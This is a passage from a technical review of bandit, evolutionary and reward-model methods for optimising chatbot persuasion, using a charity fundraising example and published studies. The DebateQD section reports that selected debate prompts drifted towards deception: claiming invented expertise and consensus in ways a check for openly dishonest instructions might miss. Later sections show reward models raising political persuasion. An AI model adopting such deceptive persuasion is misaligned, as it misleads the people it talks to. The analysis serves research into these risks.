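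Athey and colleagues found that standard bandits can be poor at collecting the data needed to learn a targeting rule. They simulated participants using responses from a pilot study and compared the rules that different ways of collecting data produced. In the setting where people's preferences varied most, choosing charities at random led to a rule worth 6.03 points on their scale of −10 to 10, while Thompson sampling led to one worth 5.99. This is probably because standard bandits abandon options before finding the subgroups that those options suit.

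The researchers proposed a repair with two parts. While collecting data, the algorithm gives every charity a minimum probability that shrinks very slowly:

minimum probability = t^(−1/16) / 8

Here t is the number of participants so far and 8 is the number of charities. The minimum starts at 12.5% and is still 7.9% after 1,500 people. Before learning the rule, the researchers discard the half of the charities that the algorithm favoured least, because it has collected less data on them. In the same setting, this method produced a rule worth 6.10 points, with about 20% less cumulative regret than random choice, compared with about 25% less for Thompson sampling. The method therefore gives up some reward during the experiment to learn a better rule.

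The differences between rules are small (around 1%) and vary with the simulation. When the researchers repeated the exercise with data from their main experiment, Thompson sampling produced a slightly better rule than random choice in the settings where preferences varied least. The finding is a good reason to keep some randomness in a bandit, but doesn't show that random choice is generally better.

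The repaired algorithm also ran on real people. About 1,500 took part in the learning phase, in ten batches, and the resulting rule was tested on a similar number. The rule scored 5.65, compared with 4.69 for showing everyone Greenpeace. Nearly all of the gain came from 437 people to whom the rule showed the National Rifle Association, which they rated 4.3 points above Greenpeace. The rule showed Planned Parenthood to 125 people, who would have rated Greenpeace 2.1 points higher.

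The researchers had also picked the charities so that targeting would help. In a pilot that included the Salvation Army, which both liberals and conservatives liked, no targeting rule was detectably better than showing everyone the Salvation Army. When one strategy has broad appeal, knowing about the user can add almost nothing.

In the Kenya and Nigeria trial, Offer-Westort and colleagues built a rule that chose among four messages according to a person's characteristics, but it did no better than the accuracy nudge alone. A second rule, limited to the nudge and Facebook's tips, reduced intentions to share false posts by 3.3 points, 1.0 point more than the nudge did (confidence interval 0.2 to 1.8). It selected the tips for about a fifth of people, who tended to be less digitally literate. The researchers suggest that the first rule fitted noise because it had four options, although the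 second rule also had a simpler target, false sharing alone. They had not preregistered the second rule. They also never used it to assign messages, so they estimated its effect from people who happened to receive the message it would have chosen.

### Comparing strategies in pairs

People may find it easier to say which of two conversations they prefer than to score one. A *dueling bandit* learns from these preferences. It shows a rater two conversations, records which one the rater prefers and updates its estimate of how often one strategy beats the other. Bouneffouf and Feraud describe a system that instead uses a language model to compare intermediate reasoning steps in pairs, because the model's scores for single steps are unreliable.

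Researchers who study dueling bandits commonly assume that one strategy beats each of the others in more than half of comparisons. There may be no such strategy, even if every rater is consistent. For example, suppose raters fall into three equally large groups. The first prefers information to story and story to pressure, the second prefers story to pressure and pressure to information, and the third prefers pressure to information and information to story. Two thirds of raters then choose information over story, two thirds choose story over pressure, and two thirds choose pressure over information.

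In such a circle, the algorithm can't find an overall winner by collecting more comparisons. If it keeps replacing its current strategy with one that beats it, it will cycle forever. The designers have to decide what "best" means, and reasonable definitions lead to different winners. In another invented example, information beats story 60% of the time, story beats pressure 80% of the time, and pressure beats information 55% of the time.

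| Definition of the best strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| Beats the most rivals (the Copeland winner) | A three-way tie |
| Highest average win rate against the other strategies (the Borda winner) | Story, with 60% |
| A random mix that no single strategy beats more than half of the time (the von Neumann winner) | Information 67% of the time, pressure 22%, story 11% |

The Borda winner is the simplest to estimate, but it depends on which strategies are being compared. Story wins here mostly because it does well against pressure. If the designers removed pressure, information would win, even though no rater had changed their mind. A preference is also only a proxy reward for a donation, since people may enjoy reading a conversation that wouldn't make them donate.

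### Large gifts, late responses and false ones

The charity's reward of 1 or 0 suits the standard guarantees, which assume that extreme rewards are impossible or very rare. Rewarding the amount given can break this assumption. If donors usually give £5, information conversations bring in £540 per 1,000 conversations and pressure conversations £420. A single gift of £1,000 after a pressure conversation would make pressure look more than twice as good as information.

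Rewards are called heavy-tailed when rare, huge values dominate the average. An algorithm can limit the effect of these values by splitting the conversations into, say, ten batches, averaging the rewards in each batch and taking the median of the ten averages. A single huge gift then distorts only one batch. With such methods, regret can still grow like log T if the rewards have a finite variance. If they don't, small gaps between strategies take even more conversations to detect. These methods also underrate strategies that attract occasional large gifts, which some charities depend on.

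Late rewards do less harm if the system records them as pending rather than as zeros. When delays are random and their average length is limited, they add a roughly fixed amount of regret that depends on how many responses are outstanding. If the charity holds 500 conversations a day and donations take a week to arrive, about 3,500 responses are outstanding at any time. Even if all of those users got pressure, the worst strategy, the charity would receive only 84 fewer donations than if they had all got information. Delay favours Thompson sampling over UCB, because a simple UCB system will send every user to the same strategy until new rewards arrive, while Thompson sampling continues to vary its choices.

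False rewards are more dangerous because they may not average out. Suppose giving information is the best strategy, but automated accounts open chats and close them whenever the chatbot gives information. A standard bandit would estimate a low reward for this strategy and rarely use it. The accounts could then keep it out of use by spoiling only the few remaining tests, whose number grows like log T. Some algorithms are designed to resist such interference. Their extra regret grows roughly in proportion to the total amount of corruption, so a few false responses can't permanently keep them from using the best strategy.

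### Bandits that steer a language model

In most of the trials above, the algorithm chose among fixed messages or charities. When a chatbot uses a language model, how the model carries out the chosen strategy may matter more than the choice itself. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with daily messages meant to encourage physical activity. Each day for up to 28 days, the 54 participants, mostly students, wrote a short reflection and received one message in reply.

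Each message used one of four techniques: asking people to monitor their activity, describing the benefits of exercise, warning of the harms of inactivity, or comparing people with others. The study picked one of five methods at random each day, and people rated how helpful the message was from 1 to 5.

| How the system chose the technique | Who wrote the message | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
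| At random | Psychologists (fixed text) | 181 | 2.62 |
| Thompson sampling | Psychologists (fixed text) | 191 | 2.76 |
| Language model | Language model | 188 | 3.79 |
| Language model with the user's history | Language model | 198 | 3.89 |
| Thompson sampling | Language model | 183 | 3.79 |

The bandit made no detectable difference, whether people or a language model wrote the messages. This is weak evidence that bandits don't help, because a comparison of this size would probably miss a difference of less than about 0.4 points between the bandit and the fixed messages. Each bandit also had to learn about four techniques from fewer than 200 ratings.

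After adjustment for other factors, the study's best and worst techniques differed by about half a point in helpfulness, while messages from the language model scored about a point higher than fixed ones. In interviews, participants complained that they had written something personal and received a generic reply. Hofer and colleagues conclude that people mainly valued a response to what they had written. If the same is true for the charity, a bandit choosing between information and story could be adjusting the less important part of the conversation. However, helpfulness is only a proxy for exercise, and 39 of the 93 people who enrolled never completed a daily assessment.

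*Facilitating Asynchronous Idea Generation and Selection with Chatbots* (Shin, Khatri and colleagues, 2025) tested a bandit on idea generation, a task without persuasion. In the study, 48 people used either a chatbot with a set procedure or one in which a bandit chose what to suggest. Both chatbots helped people build on one another's ideas, but the one with the set procedure produced more varied ideas.

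*Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego, 2026) reports a far larger effect for a financial advice system, but only in simulation. A contextual bandit chose among four strategies for getting a website visitor to contact an adviser: suggesting a meeting directly, building trust with balanced information, showing calculations of future savings, or presenting the meeting as a chance to ask questions. The full system succeeded in 78.1% of conversations, compared with 46.1% for a chatbot that had only a written prompt.

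All 60,425 sessions were simulated, with a language model playing the visitor in one of six roles. The researchers based browsing patterns on web traffic data, but this doesn't make the visitor's answers realistic. The full system included a feedback controller that limited how much resistance the simulated visitor could report on each turn, which no controller can do with a real person. A conversation counted as a success only if the visitor agreed to contact an adviser and the resistance score had fallen, so the controller partly determined which conversations succeeded. Liss and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't calibrated it for real people, who are much less predictable. The comparison chatbot also lacked other parts of the system besides the bandit. The 32-point gain is therefore not an estimate of how much a bandit would help with human visitors.

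## Evolutionary selection of conversational strategies

Unlike a bandit algorithm, evolutionary search generates new strategies as it runs. It relies on the same noisy rewards, though, and each new strategy has to be tested in its own conversations.

### One generation

Suppose the charity starts with 20 prompts, some variants of the information strategy and the rest variants of the story or pressure strategies. One cycle of the search, called a generation, has four steps.

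1. The chatbot holds 200 conversations with each prompt. A prompt's fitness is the share of users who donate.
2. The system keeps the ten prompts with the highest fitness and discards the rest.
3. A language model writes ten new prompts from the survivors. It may rewrite a single prompt, for example by moving the explanation of costs to the start (mutation), or merge parts of two prompts (recombination, also called crossover).
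4. The ten survivors and the ten new prompts form the next generation, and the system scores them in turn.

Older evolutionary algorithms mutate a candidate by changing symbols at random, which would turn most prompts into nonsense. A language model produces readable variants instead. *EvoPrompt* starts with a mix of prompts written by people and by language models, and uses a language model for both mutation and crossover. *Promptbreeder* (2023) evolves both the prompts and the instructions that tell the language model how to mutate them.

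In *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether evolving prompts requires both mutation and crossover. They used the prompts to decide whether a support request needed a human consultant. After two generations, average accuracy had risen from 62.6% to 68.0% with both operations, but only to 64.0% without mutation and 63.3% without crossover. But the test had only 30 examples, so the best prompt's improvement from 66.7% to 73.3% amounts to two more correct answers.

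### The replicator equation

Biologists describe the effect of selection alone with the replicator equation. If x is a strategy's share of conversations and f is its average reward, the version for separate generations is

new share of strategy i = xᵢ × fᵢ / f̄

where f̄ is the average reward over all strategies, weighted by their shares. A strategy grows if it does better than this average. In the running example, with its invented donation rates and equal starting shares, f̄ is 9.4%. Information's share therefore rises from 33.3% to 33.3% × 10.8/9.4 = 38.3% in the first generation.

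| Generation | Information | Story | Pressure | Average donation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 38.3% | 31.9% | 29.8% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 59.3% | 23.8% | 16.9% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 80.5% | 13.0% | 6.5% | 10.4% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 10.7% |

The ratio of the information strategy's share to the story strategy's share grows by a factor of 10.8/9.0 = 1.2 each generation. If the two shares start equal, the information strategy's share is about six times as large after ten generations.

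When shares change continuously, the equation becomes

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Dividing both sides by xᵢ shows that the logarithm of a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to the strategy's advantage over the average. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) interprets this as Bayesian learning, with shares as degrees of belief and fitness as evidence. The numbers in the table fit this interpretation. If all three strategies were equally likely beforehand and ten people in a row donated after hearing the same unknown strategy, the probability that the strategy was information would be 80.5%.

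The replicator equation assumes that fitness is known exactly and that the population is large enough for chance not to matter. It also does not introduce new strategies, so a strategy whose share is zero stays at zero. Keeping only the top half of the prompts is harsher than the replicator equation, because a prompt that narrowly misses the cut loses its whole share at once.

### The link to reinforcement learning

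A single learner that has no population at all can follow the same equation. In a learning rule proposed by the economist John Cross, the learner picks strategy i with probability xᵢ and receives a reward r between 0 and 1. It then updates its probabilities:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + α r (1 − xᵢ)  
xⱼ ← xⱼ − α r xⱼ for every other strategy j

Here α is the step size. With α = 0.1 and three equally likely strategies, a donation after a chat that used the information strategy raises that strategy's probability from 33.3% to 40% and lowers the other two to 30% each. If the user doesn't donate, the probabilities stay the same.

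The average effect of one conversation follows from adding up the cases. Strategy i is used with probability xᵢ and then gains α fᵢ (1 − xᵢ) on average. Each other strategy j is used with probability xⱼ and then costs strategy i an average of α fⱼ xᵢ. The total is

expected change in xᵢ = α xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

which is the replicator equation multiplied by the step size. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved in 1997 that the learner's actual path, and not just its average step, approaches the replicator path as α goes to zero. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) restates the result for two learners playing a game against each other, and *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) derives the same equation from several other learning rules.

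The proof covers any fixed period of time, with the number of conversations in that period growing as the step size shrinks. It doesn't cover the long-run behaviour of a learner with a fixed step size. Cross's rule eventually settles on one strategy permanently, and it can be the wrong one. If the charity's learner chooses only between information and story, starting from equal probabilities, it wrongly settles on story about 14% of the time with a step size of 0.1. A step size of 0.01 makes this mistake very unlikely, but information then takes about 7,700 conversations to reach a probability of 80%. Updating in small batches doesn't remove the randomness. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011) plots a learner with batches of five observations, and its path fluctuates visibly around the smooth replicator curve.

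Exploration also breaks the link, because a learner that deliberately keeps trying every strategy never lets the weaker ones die out. Its equation therefore has an extra term that pulls the strategies' shares back towards equality. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) describes work by Leonardos and Piliouras in which this term can change which outcomes are stable in games between several learners.

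Reinforcement learning on a language model departs further from the replicator equation, because all of the model's replies depend on the same weights. Training that makes one way of talking more likely can also make similar ones more likely, whatever rewards they earned. The equation is a reasonable first approximation of how rewards change a strategy's frequency, but it can't predict how a particular chatbot will change during training.

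### Misranking and the lucky winner

The charity doesn't know its strategies' true donation rates. With 200 conversations each, the difference between the observed rates of information and story has a standard error of about 3 percentage points:

√[(0.0963 + 0.0819) / 200] = 0.030

The true difference between information and story is only 1.8 points, or 0.6 standard errors, so story outscores information about 27% of the time if the system breaks ties at random. Pressure outscores information about 21% of the time. Information comes first among the three in only about 64% of tests, so a system that kept only the top strategy after one generation would often discard the best one.

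Noise also inflates the winner's score. Suppose that 20 strategies all truly earn 10%. With 200 conversations each, their observed rates scatter around 10% with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The highest of 20 random draws lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best strategy will appear to earn

10% + 1.87 × 2.1% ≈ 14%

In another 200 conversations it would probably fall back to about 10%. A charity that published the first figure would be claiming a 40% improvement that didn't exist.

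In *Enhancing Evolutionary Conversion Rate Optimization via Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, Qiu and Miikkulainen (2018) worked on Sentient Ascend, a commercial system that evolves web pages to increase the share of visitors who buy or register. They warn that the winning page is most likely "one that got lucky with evaluations" rather than the best one.

### Convergence theorems under noise

When fitness is measured without noise, an evolutionary algorithm will eventually find the best candidate if it always keeps the best one so far and its mutations can turn any candidate into any other. This classical guarantee does not bound how long the search takes. Bounds on search time exist for noisy fitness, but only for very simple problems.

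Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, studied an algorithm that keeps one candidate, mutates it, and switches to the mutant if the mutant scores at least as well. The candidates are strings of n zeros and ones, and a string's fitness is the number of ones before its first zero. With probability q, noise flips one random symbol just before the algorithm measures the fitness. If each mutation also flips one symbol, the expected number of steps to find and correctly score the best string is at most

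(1 + q) n² / (1 − q)² + 3q / (2(1 − q))

For strings of 100 symbols and a 20% chance of noise, this is 18,750 steps, compared with 10,000 when there is no noise.

Surprisingly, this holds only when the algorithm keeps a candidate's first score. If it measures the current candidate again before each comparison, it can tolerate only noise rates of about (log n)/n², which shrink quickly as the strings get longer. Each new measurement can underrate a good candidate and lead the algorithm to replace it with a worse one. A score that is too high does less damage, because the algorithm can overcome it by finding a candidate that really is that good.

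This solution assumes that mutation changes fitness more than noise does, but the opposite is true for the charity. If a story prompt scores 14% by luck and the system never retests it, other strategies can match that score only by luck, because none in the running example has a true rate that high. The information strategy would match it in only about 9% of 200-conversation tests. The theorem is therefore a poor reason for a chatbot operator to skip retesting.

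None of these results guarantees that a language model's mutations will find the best conversation strategy. The proofs rely on knowing how likely a mutation is to produce an improvement, which nobody knows for a language model rewriting a fundraising prompt. There may also be good prompts that the model would never write, and its biases can change prompts in ways unrelated to fitness, such as making them longer.

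### Ways to reduce the effect of noise

The simplest remedy is to average over more conversations. With 800 conversations per strategy instead of 200, story outscores information about 11% of the time, and with 2,000, about 3%. But testing 20 strategies with 2,000 conversations each takes 40,000 conversations per generation. *Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (2018) reviews proofs that algorithms designed for exact fitness can work with noisy fitness if measurements are repeated.

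Taking more measurements per candidate does not always help the search, even apart from the extra data required. In *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails*, Qian, Bian and colleagues (2018) proved that, on the same string problem, increasing the number of measurements can reduce the running time from exponential to polynomial, but increasing it further can make the running time exponential again. In other examples, no fixed number of measurements works but a larger population does. These are constructed cases, and the sampling error in donation rates is better behaved.

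A larger population makes it less likely that bad luck eliminates every good strategy. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) states the theoretical case in its title. But if the total number of conversations is fixed, adding strategies leaves fewer conversations for each. If the charity spread 4,000 conversations over 100 strategies that all had a true success rate of 10%, each would get 40 conversations, and the best would appear to succeed about 23% of the time. A larger population can therefore help the search continue in the right direction while making the top strategy's measured success rate even less reliable.

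Re-evaluation corrects that score. The charity could take the five best prompts from the last generation, hold 800 new conversations with each, and use only the new results to choose the winner and estimate its donation rate. New conversations are needed because the old scores are high partly by luck. The new winner's score will still be slightly inflated, since the charity again picks the highest of five, but much less than before.

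Racing divides the conversations unevenly by dropping the weaker strategies in rounds. With 4,000 conversations, the charity could give 20 strategies 50 conversations each, the best ten another 100 each, the best five another 200 each, and the best two another 500 each. Each finalist would then have 850 conversations. If the finalists were the information and story strategies, story would come out ahead about 11% of the time, compared with 27% under an even split. However, racing might already have eliminated information after 50 unlucky conversations.

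Qiu and Miikkulainen tested related methods on simulated web traffic. Visitors bought something about 5% of the time on an average page and 8.5% of the time on the best of 17,280 possible pages. Each generation had 20 pages and 10,000 visits. Allocating those visits with Thompson sampling, or with a racing method that drops the worst page after each phase, produced better pages and more purchases during the search than splitting them evenly. A UCB algorithm behaved much like an even split because its exploration bonus was large compared with the purchase rates.

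In simulation, saving some traffic for a final test of the 20 best pages led to a better winner. Over 15 generations, the version with the final test used 160,000 visits, while the versions without it used 165,000. These results are averages over 500 simulated runs, so they are reliable for the simulator, but the simulated visitors never changed their preferences and every visit was independent of the others.

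For an operator who cares about the final choice, a race followed by a fresh test of the finalists seems the best use of a limited number of conversations. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) applies a similar idea to pairwise comparisons. It uses Thompson sampling to choose which two prompts to compare next, and mutates the prompts that have done best.

### Loss of diversity

A population can lose its variety even if no strategy is better than any other. Suppose a system starts with 20 different but equally good prompts, and in each generation it keeps ten by chance and makes one exact copy of each. The probability that two prompts picked from the population descend from different originals falls to 18/19 of its previous value each generation, reaching about 34% after 20 generations. This loss of variety will look like convergence on a successful strategy.

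Mutation restores some variety, but a language model given the current winners may mostly paraphrase them. Real differences in fitness speed up the loss of variety. In the replicator example, pressure makes up 6.5% of the population after ten generations. In a population of 20 prompts, that is about one prompt, which a single unlucky test could remove. The charity may welcome the loss of pressure, but the same process can remove a harmless strategy that suits a minority of users or would be useful if the mix of users changed.

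*Quality-diversity* methods keep strategies varied by dividing them into categories and selecting within each one. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) used this approach in DebateQD, the closest published experiment to an evolutionary search over persuasion strategies.

### DebateQD

In DebateQD, two language models read a text and argue for opposite answers to a question about it. A third model, the judge, sees only the debate and decides which answer seems right. The debaters, the judges and the model that wrote new prompts were all versions of Qwen2.5, an openly available language model. No people took part in the debates or judged them.

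The search began with 35 short prompts, five in each of seven families: rationality, social proof, authority, liking, emotional appeal, deception and inept persuasion. In each of 20 generations, the researchers removed the lower half of the prompts in the first six families and asked the language model to write replacements inspired by the survivors. The inept persuasion family was a control, in which they removed the best prompts instead of the worst.

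Prompts earned their fitness in tournaments that paired opponents of similar strength. Each pair debated four times, so that both prompts defended the right and the wrong answer and both spoke first and second. The researchers limited each argument to 150 words, because language models tend to favour longer answers. They then calculated an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength borrowed from chess:

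probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time.

In the run shown in the paper, which used the smallest model and 100 questions, rationality led for most of the search and reached more than 750 points by generation 16. Deception overtook it in the last two generations. Inept persuasion stayed below 300 points, so the selection was clearly working. Because this was a single run that ended soon after the lead changed, it doesn't establish that deception wins in the long run. Reedi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that optimising for persuasion alone can encourage deception and should be avoided.

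The design also prevents a direct test of whether deception would take over a population. Each family kept its own places regardless of performance, so deceptive prompts could gain rating points but not displace rational ones.

The deception family lost most of its variety. In the paper's example, the five original prompts included instructions to lie, invent data and exaggerate qualifications. By generation 20, all five were long variations on claiming outstanding expertise and widespread agreement. None of the visible text still told the model to lie, but any career achievements it cited would be false, because a language model has none. A search for openly dishonest instructions could easily have missed these prompts.

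Across all families, the strategies were still more varied than those from a comparison method that generated the same number of prompts without selection. Their average distance in meaning was 0.366, compared with 0.296. The separate families probably explain much of this difference. Prompts also became much longer, growing in the rationality family from about 10 words to more than 200 in one run. Longer instructions may be more useful, but Reedi and colleagues note that the judge's preference for length and the language model's writing style could also explain the growth.

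The paper's main claim is about generalisation, or how well results hold up on new questions. The researchers ran a second version of the search in which pairs of prompts gained points when the judge chose the correct answer. They then compared the judge's accuracy on the questions used in the search with its accuracy on new ones. A positive gap means the judge was less accurate on the new questions.

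| Model size (billions of weights) | Questions | Gap after optimising for persuasion (points) | Gap after optimising for truth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | −2.3 | 11.7 |
| 7 | 100 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 32 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 32 | 100 | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| 72 | 3 | −7.1 | 2.6 |
| 72 | 100 | −0.4 | 2.8 |

The gap was smaller after optimising for persuasion than for truth in 10 of the 12 combinations of model size and number of questions. The largest difference, 13.9 points, comes from a search with only three questions, where the result depends heavily on whether the three new questions were easier. The confidence intervals apparently account for variation between prompts but not for the choice of questions. With 100 questions, optimising for persuasion did better by 0.6 points for the smallest model and 3.2 for the largest, while optimising for truth did better by 1.6 points for the middle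 one. A small gap also doesn't mean high accuracy, although prompts optimised for persuasion often matched or beat the others on new questions.

In one set of debates, more persuasive prompts also went with more accurate judgements, at a correlation of 0.89. This figure covers all families, including one the researchers deliberately kept bad, which would tend to strengthen the correlation. They also measured accuracy in debates where both sides used the same strategy. A deceptive debater therefore faced an equally persuasive opponent who could point out the truth, whereas a charity's chatbot has no such opponent.

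The most important limitation is that a language model judged every debate. DebateQD shows which prompts persuade Qwen2.5 to choose an answer about a text it hasn't read. People may be more or less suspicious than Qwen2.5 of boasts about expertise, and they have reasons for giving money besides being persuaded by an argument. The experiment shows that evolutionary search can arrive at deception when deception scores well, but it doesn't show how well deception would score with people.

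### Evolution with real people

There is very little evidence on evolving conversation strategies with people's responses as the measure of fitness. DebateQD used a language model's responses, and no published experiment seems to have done the same with human users, though companies may have run such tests privately.

*LLMs as Debate Partners* (Aryan, 2024) is the closest work to this topic. It describes DebateBrawl, a system that debated people and evolved the weights it gave to credibility, emotion and logic. People argued against it in 23 debates, but language models and fixed scoring rules assessed the arguments, so people's reactions didn't directly determine fitness. The system averaged 2.72 out of 10 and its human opponents 2.67. The paper reports that the most successful strategies emphasised emotion, but so few debates are weak evidence for this. It also reports that 85% of users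 felt their debating had improved, but the survey covered ten people, and 85% of ten is not a whole number.

The evolution of web pages has a better record of using human responses. *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation* (Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues, 2017) describes how Sentient Ascend tested its pages on large numbers of real visitors, and reports improvements of more than 43% over human designs. A designer had specified every option in advance, such as the colour of a button, so the search could only find new combinations of these options.

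Language models have since begun to propose the variants that such live tests compare. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, that writes new rules for recommending products and scores them on live users. The system doesn't talk to users. To score a rule, it multiplies each measured change by a confidence weight between 0 and 1, so that noisy results count for less, and subtracts a penalty if the rule harms other measures the company wants to protect. The company reports a 4.8% increase in the value of goods in one shopping measure.

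Wang and colleagues at LinkedIn evolved prompts for a chatbot, but they used language models and fixed rules to score the prompts' fitness. Real users took part only in a two-week test of the finished system, in which the share of questions resolved without human help rose by 9.0 percentage points. The new system also looked up information differently, so the test doesn't show how much the evolved prompts contributed. *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (2024) describes a method designed to learn from people's preferences between pairs of responses, but the method uses a bandit algorithm to choose prompts and doesn't evolve new ones.

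The number of conversations required probably explains much of the gap in the evidence. A search with 20 prompts, 200 conversations per prompt and 20 generations needs 80,000 conversations with people, and even then its rankings would be unreliable. An operator could avoid most of these by having a language model score the early generations and testing only the finalists on people. But by then the search might have discarded strategies that would have worked on people because the language model gave them low scores.

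## Training against a model that predicts human responses

A reward model, which predicts people's responses from past ones, lets an operator test far more replies than people could read. Without one, a charity comparing twelve replies at each turn would need twelve similar users at the same point in the same conversation.

Reinforcement learning also needs these predictions to score individual replies. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the artificial characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wants more engagement, but a count of active users doesn't show which words in which reply to change. A reward model scores each reply, so training can make the high-scoring ones more likely.

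The drawback is that the optimiser targets people's predicted responses rather than their actual ones, and some of the predictions will be wrong.

### How developers train a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model that developers have altered to produce a number instead of text. In the simplest case, they label each past reply with a single outcome, such as 1 if the user wrote back and 0 if not, and train the model to predict the probability of a 1.

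Other reward models learn from pairs of replies to the same message, with a label for the one that did better. The standard formula for pairs, the Bradley-Terry model, has the same shape as the Elo rating in DebateQD:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If reply A scores 1.2 and reply B scores 0.7, A should win 62% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss:

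loss = −ln(probability that the model gave to the actual winner)

The loss here is 0.47 if A really did better and 0.97 if B did.

Pairs of texts are useful training data because the effects of whatever the two texts share cancel out. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, used about 7 million pairs to predict which advertising text would get more clicks. Each pair came from an advertiser who had run several texts with the same picture, title and audience. A reward model trained on the click rates of single advertisements was worse at ranking similar texts than one trained on the pairs.

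Even the better model picked the winner of a new pair only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Noise in the labels is probably part of the reason. The researchers required at least 2,000 views per text. With exactly that many, two texts with true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3% would finish in the right order only about 64% of the time, so even a perfect model would often seem wrong.

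In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured the damage from such noise at Alibaba, a Chinese online shopping company. They trained a language model to write product titles by learning directly from pairs of titles, without a separate reward model. The trained model ranked new pairs correctly 52.3% of the time when its training pairs came from products with at most 100 views, and 57.6% of the time when they came from products with more than 500 views.

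After learning from 50,000 pairs, their first full version won only 42.1% of live comparisons with titles written by people. Each pair matched a human title with a machine-written one that had beaten it, but the titles had so few views that many of the winners were presumably lucky. The researchers then ran every test twice in parallel and halved the weight of pairs whose order differed between the two runs. They also gave more weight to larger differences and made the candidate titles more varied. The resulting system raised the click rate by 1.11% compared with human titles.

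### Choosing the best of several replies

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-k*. At each turn, the language model writes k candidate replies, the reward model scores them, and the system sends the one with the highest score. The language model's weights stay the same. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the expected improvement in a reply is

gain = ρ × s × m

The expected gain is ρ × s × m, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and true reward, s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true rewards, and m is how far the highest of k random draws lies above the mean on average, in standard deviations. For 4, 12 and 20 candidates, m is 1.03, 1.63 and 1.87. With invented values of 0.3 for the correlation and 5 points for the standard deviation, 12 candidates would give a gain of 2.4 points. Going from 12 to 20 means writing 67% more candidates but increases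 the gain by only 15%. If the candidates are all alike, s is small and even an excellent reward model can't help much.

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried best-of-k on Chai, an app where people chat with characters. In one experiment, they compared three reward models over 30 days, each with its own group of new users. The table shows the changes relative to a chatbot without a reward model.

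| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Users who return on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations the most produced the smallest increase in returning users. The margins of error for returning users are about 4.5 points, so the order of the top two rewards on this measure is uncertain, but both did clearly better than the reward based only on whether users wrote back. If Chai had looked only at conversation length, which it could measure within a day, it would have chosen the wrong reward model.

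Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the top rating of four stars 84% of the time. A reward model that predicted four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. One that predicted at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%, apparently because the rare low ratings were the informative ones.

Generating more candidates also makes users wait longer for each reply. Raising k from 4 to 16 lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but when the researchers deliberately delayed replies, each extra second shortened conversations by about 3%. The paper is an unfinished draft, with placeholders where some figures should be, so its smaller results deserve caution.

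### Political persuasion with a reward model

Chai's users were looking for entertainment, and its rewards did not measure whether their beliefs changed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of a reward model for persuasion. Its three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

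The researchers measured attitude change much as in the later experiments, with a control group and ratings before and after the conversation. People could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation ran to seven exchanges and lasted nine minutes.

Software gave the model one of eight strategies at random:

- presenting facts and evidence
- telling stories
- showing that other people agree
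- appealing to the listener's moral values
- drawing out the listener's views before arguing
- using techniques from parliamentary debate
- choosing freely among all of these
- simply being as persuasive as possible (the basic instruction)

The researchers used 56,283 conversations from the first experiment to train a reward model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, to predict from a partial conversation how persuasive the whole would be. At each turn, the model chose from 12 candidate replies in the second experiment and 20 in the third.

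| Change | Effect on attitude change (points) |
|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies, open models | +2.32 |
| Reward model chooses replies, commercial models | +0.63 |
| Training the model to imitate successful conversations | +0.26 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Facts and evidence instead of the basic instruction | +2.29 |
| Next-best strategy instead of the basic instruction | +1.37 |
| Personalisation | +0.43 |
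| Ten times as much computing power in the model's original training | +1.59 |

The open models were two sizes of Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download. The reward model raised the smaller one's effect from about 6 points of attitude change to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group that can't afford a large model could make a small one about as persuasive if it had the conversations to train on.

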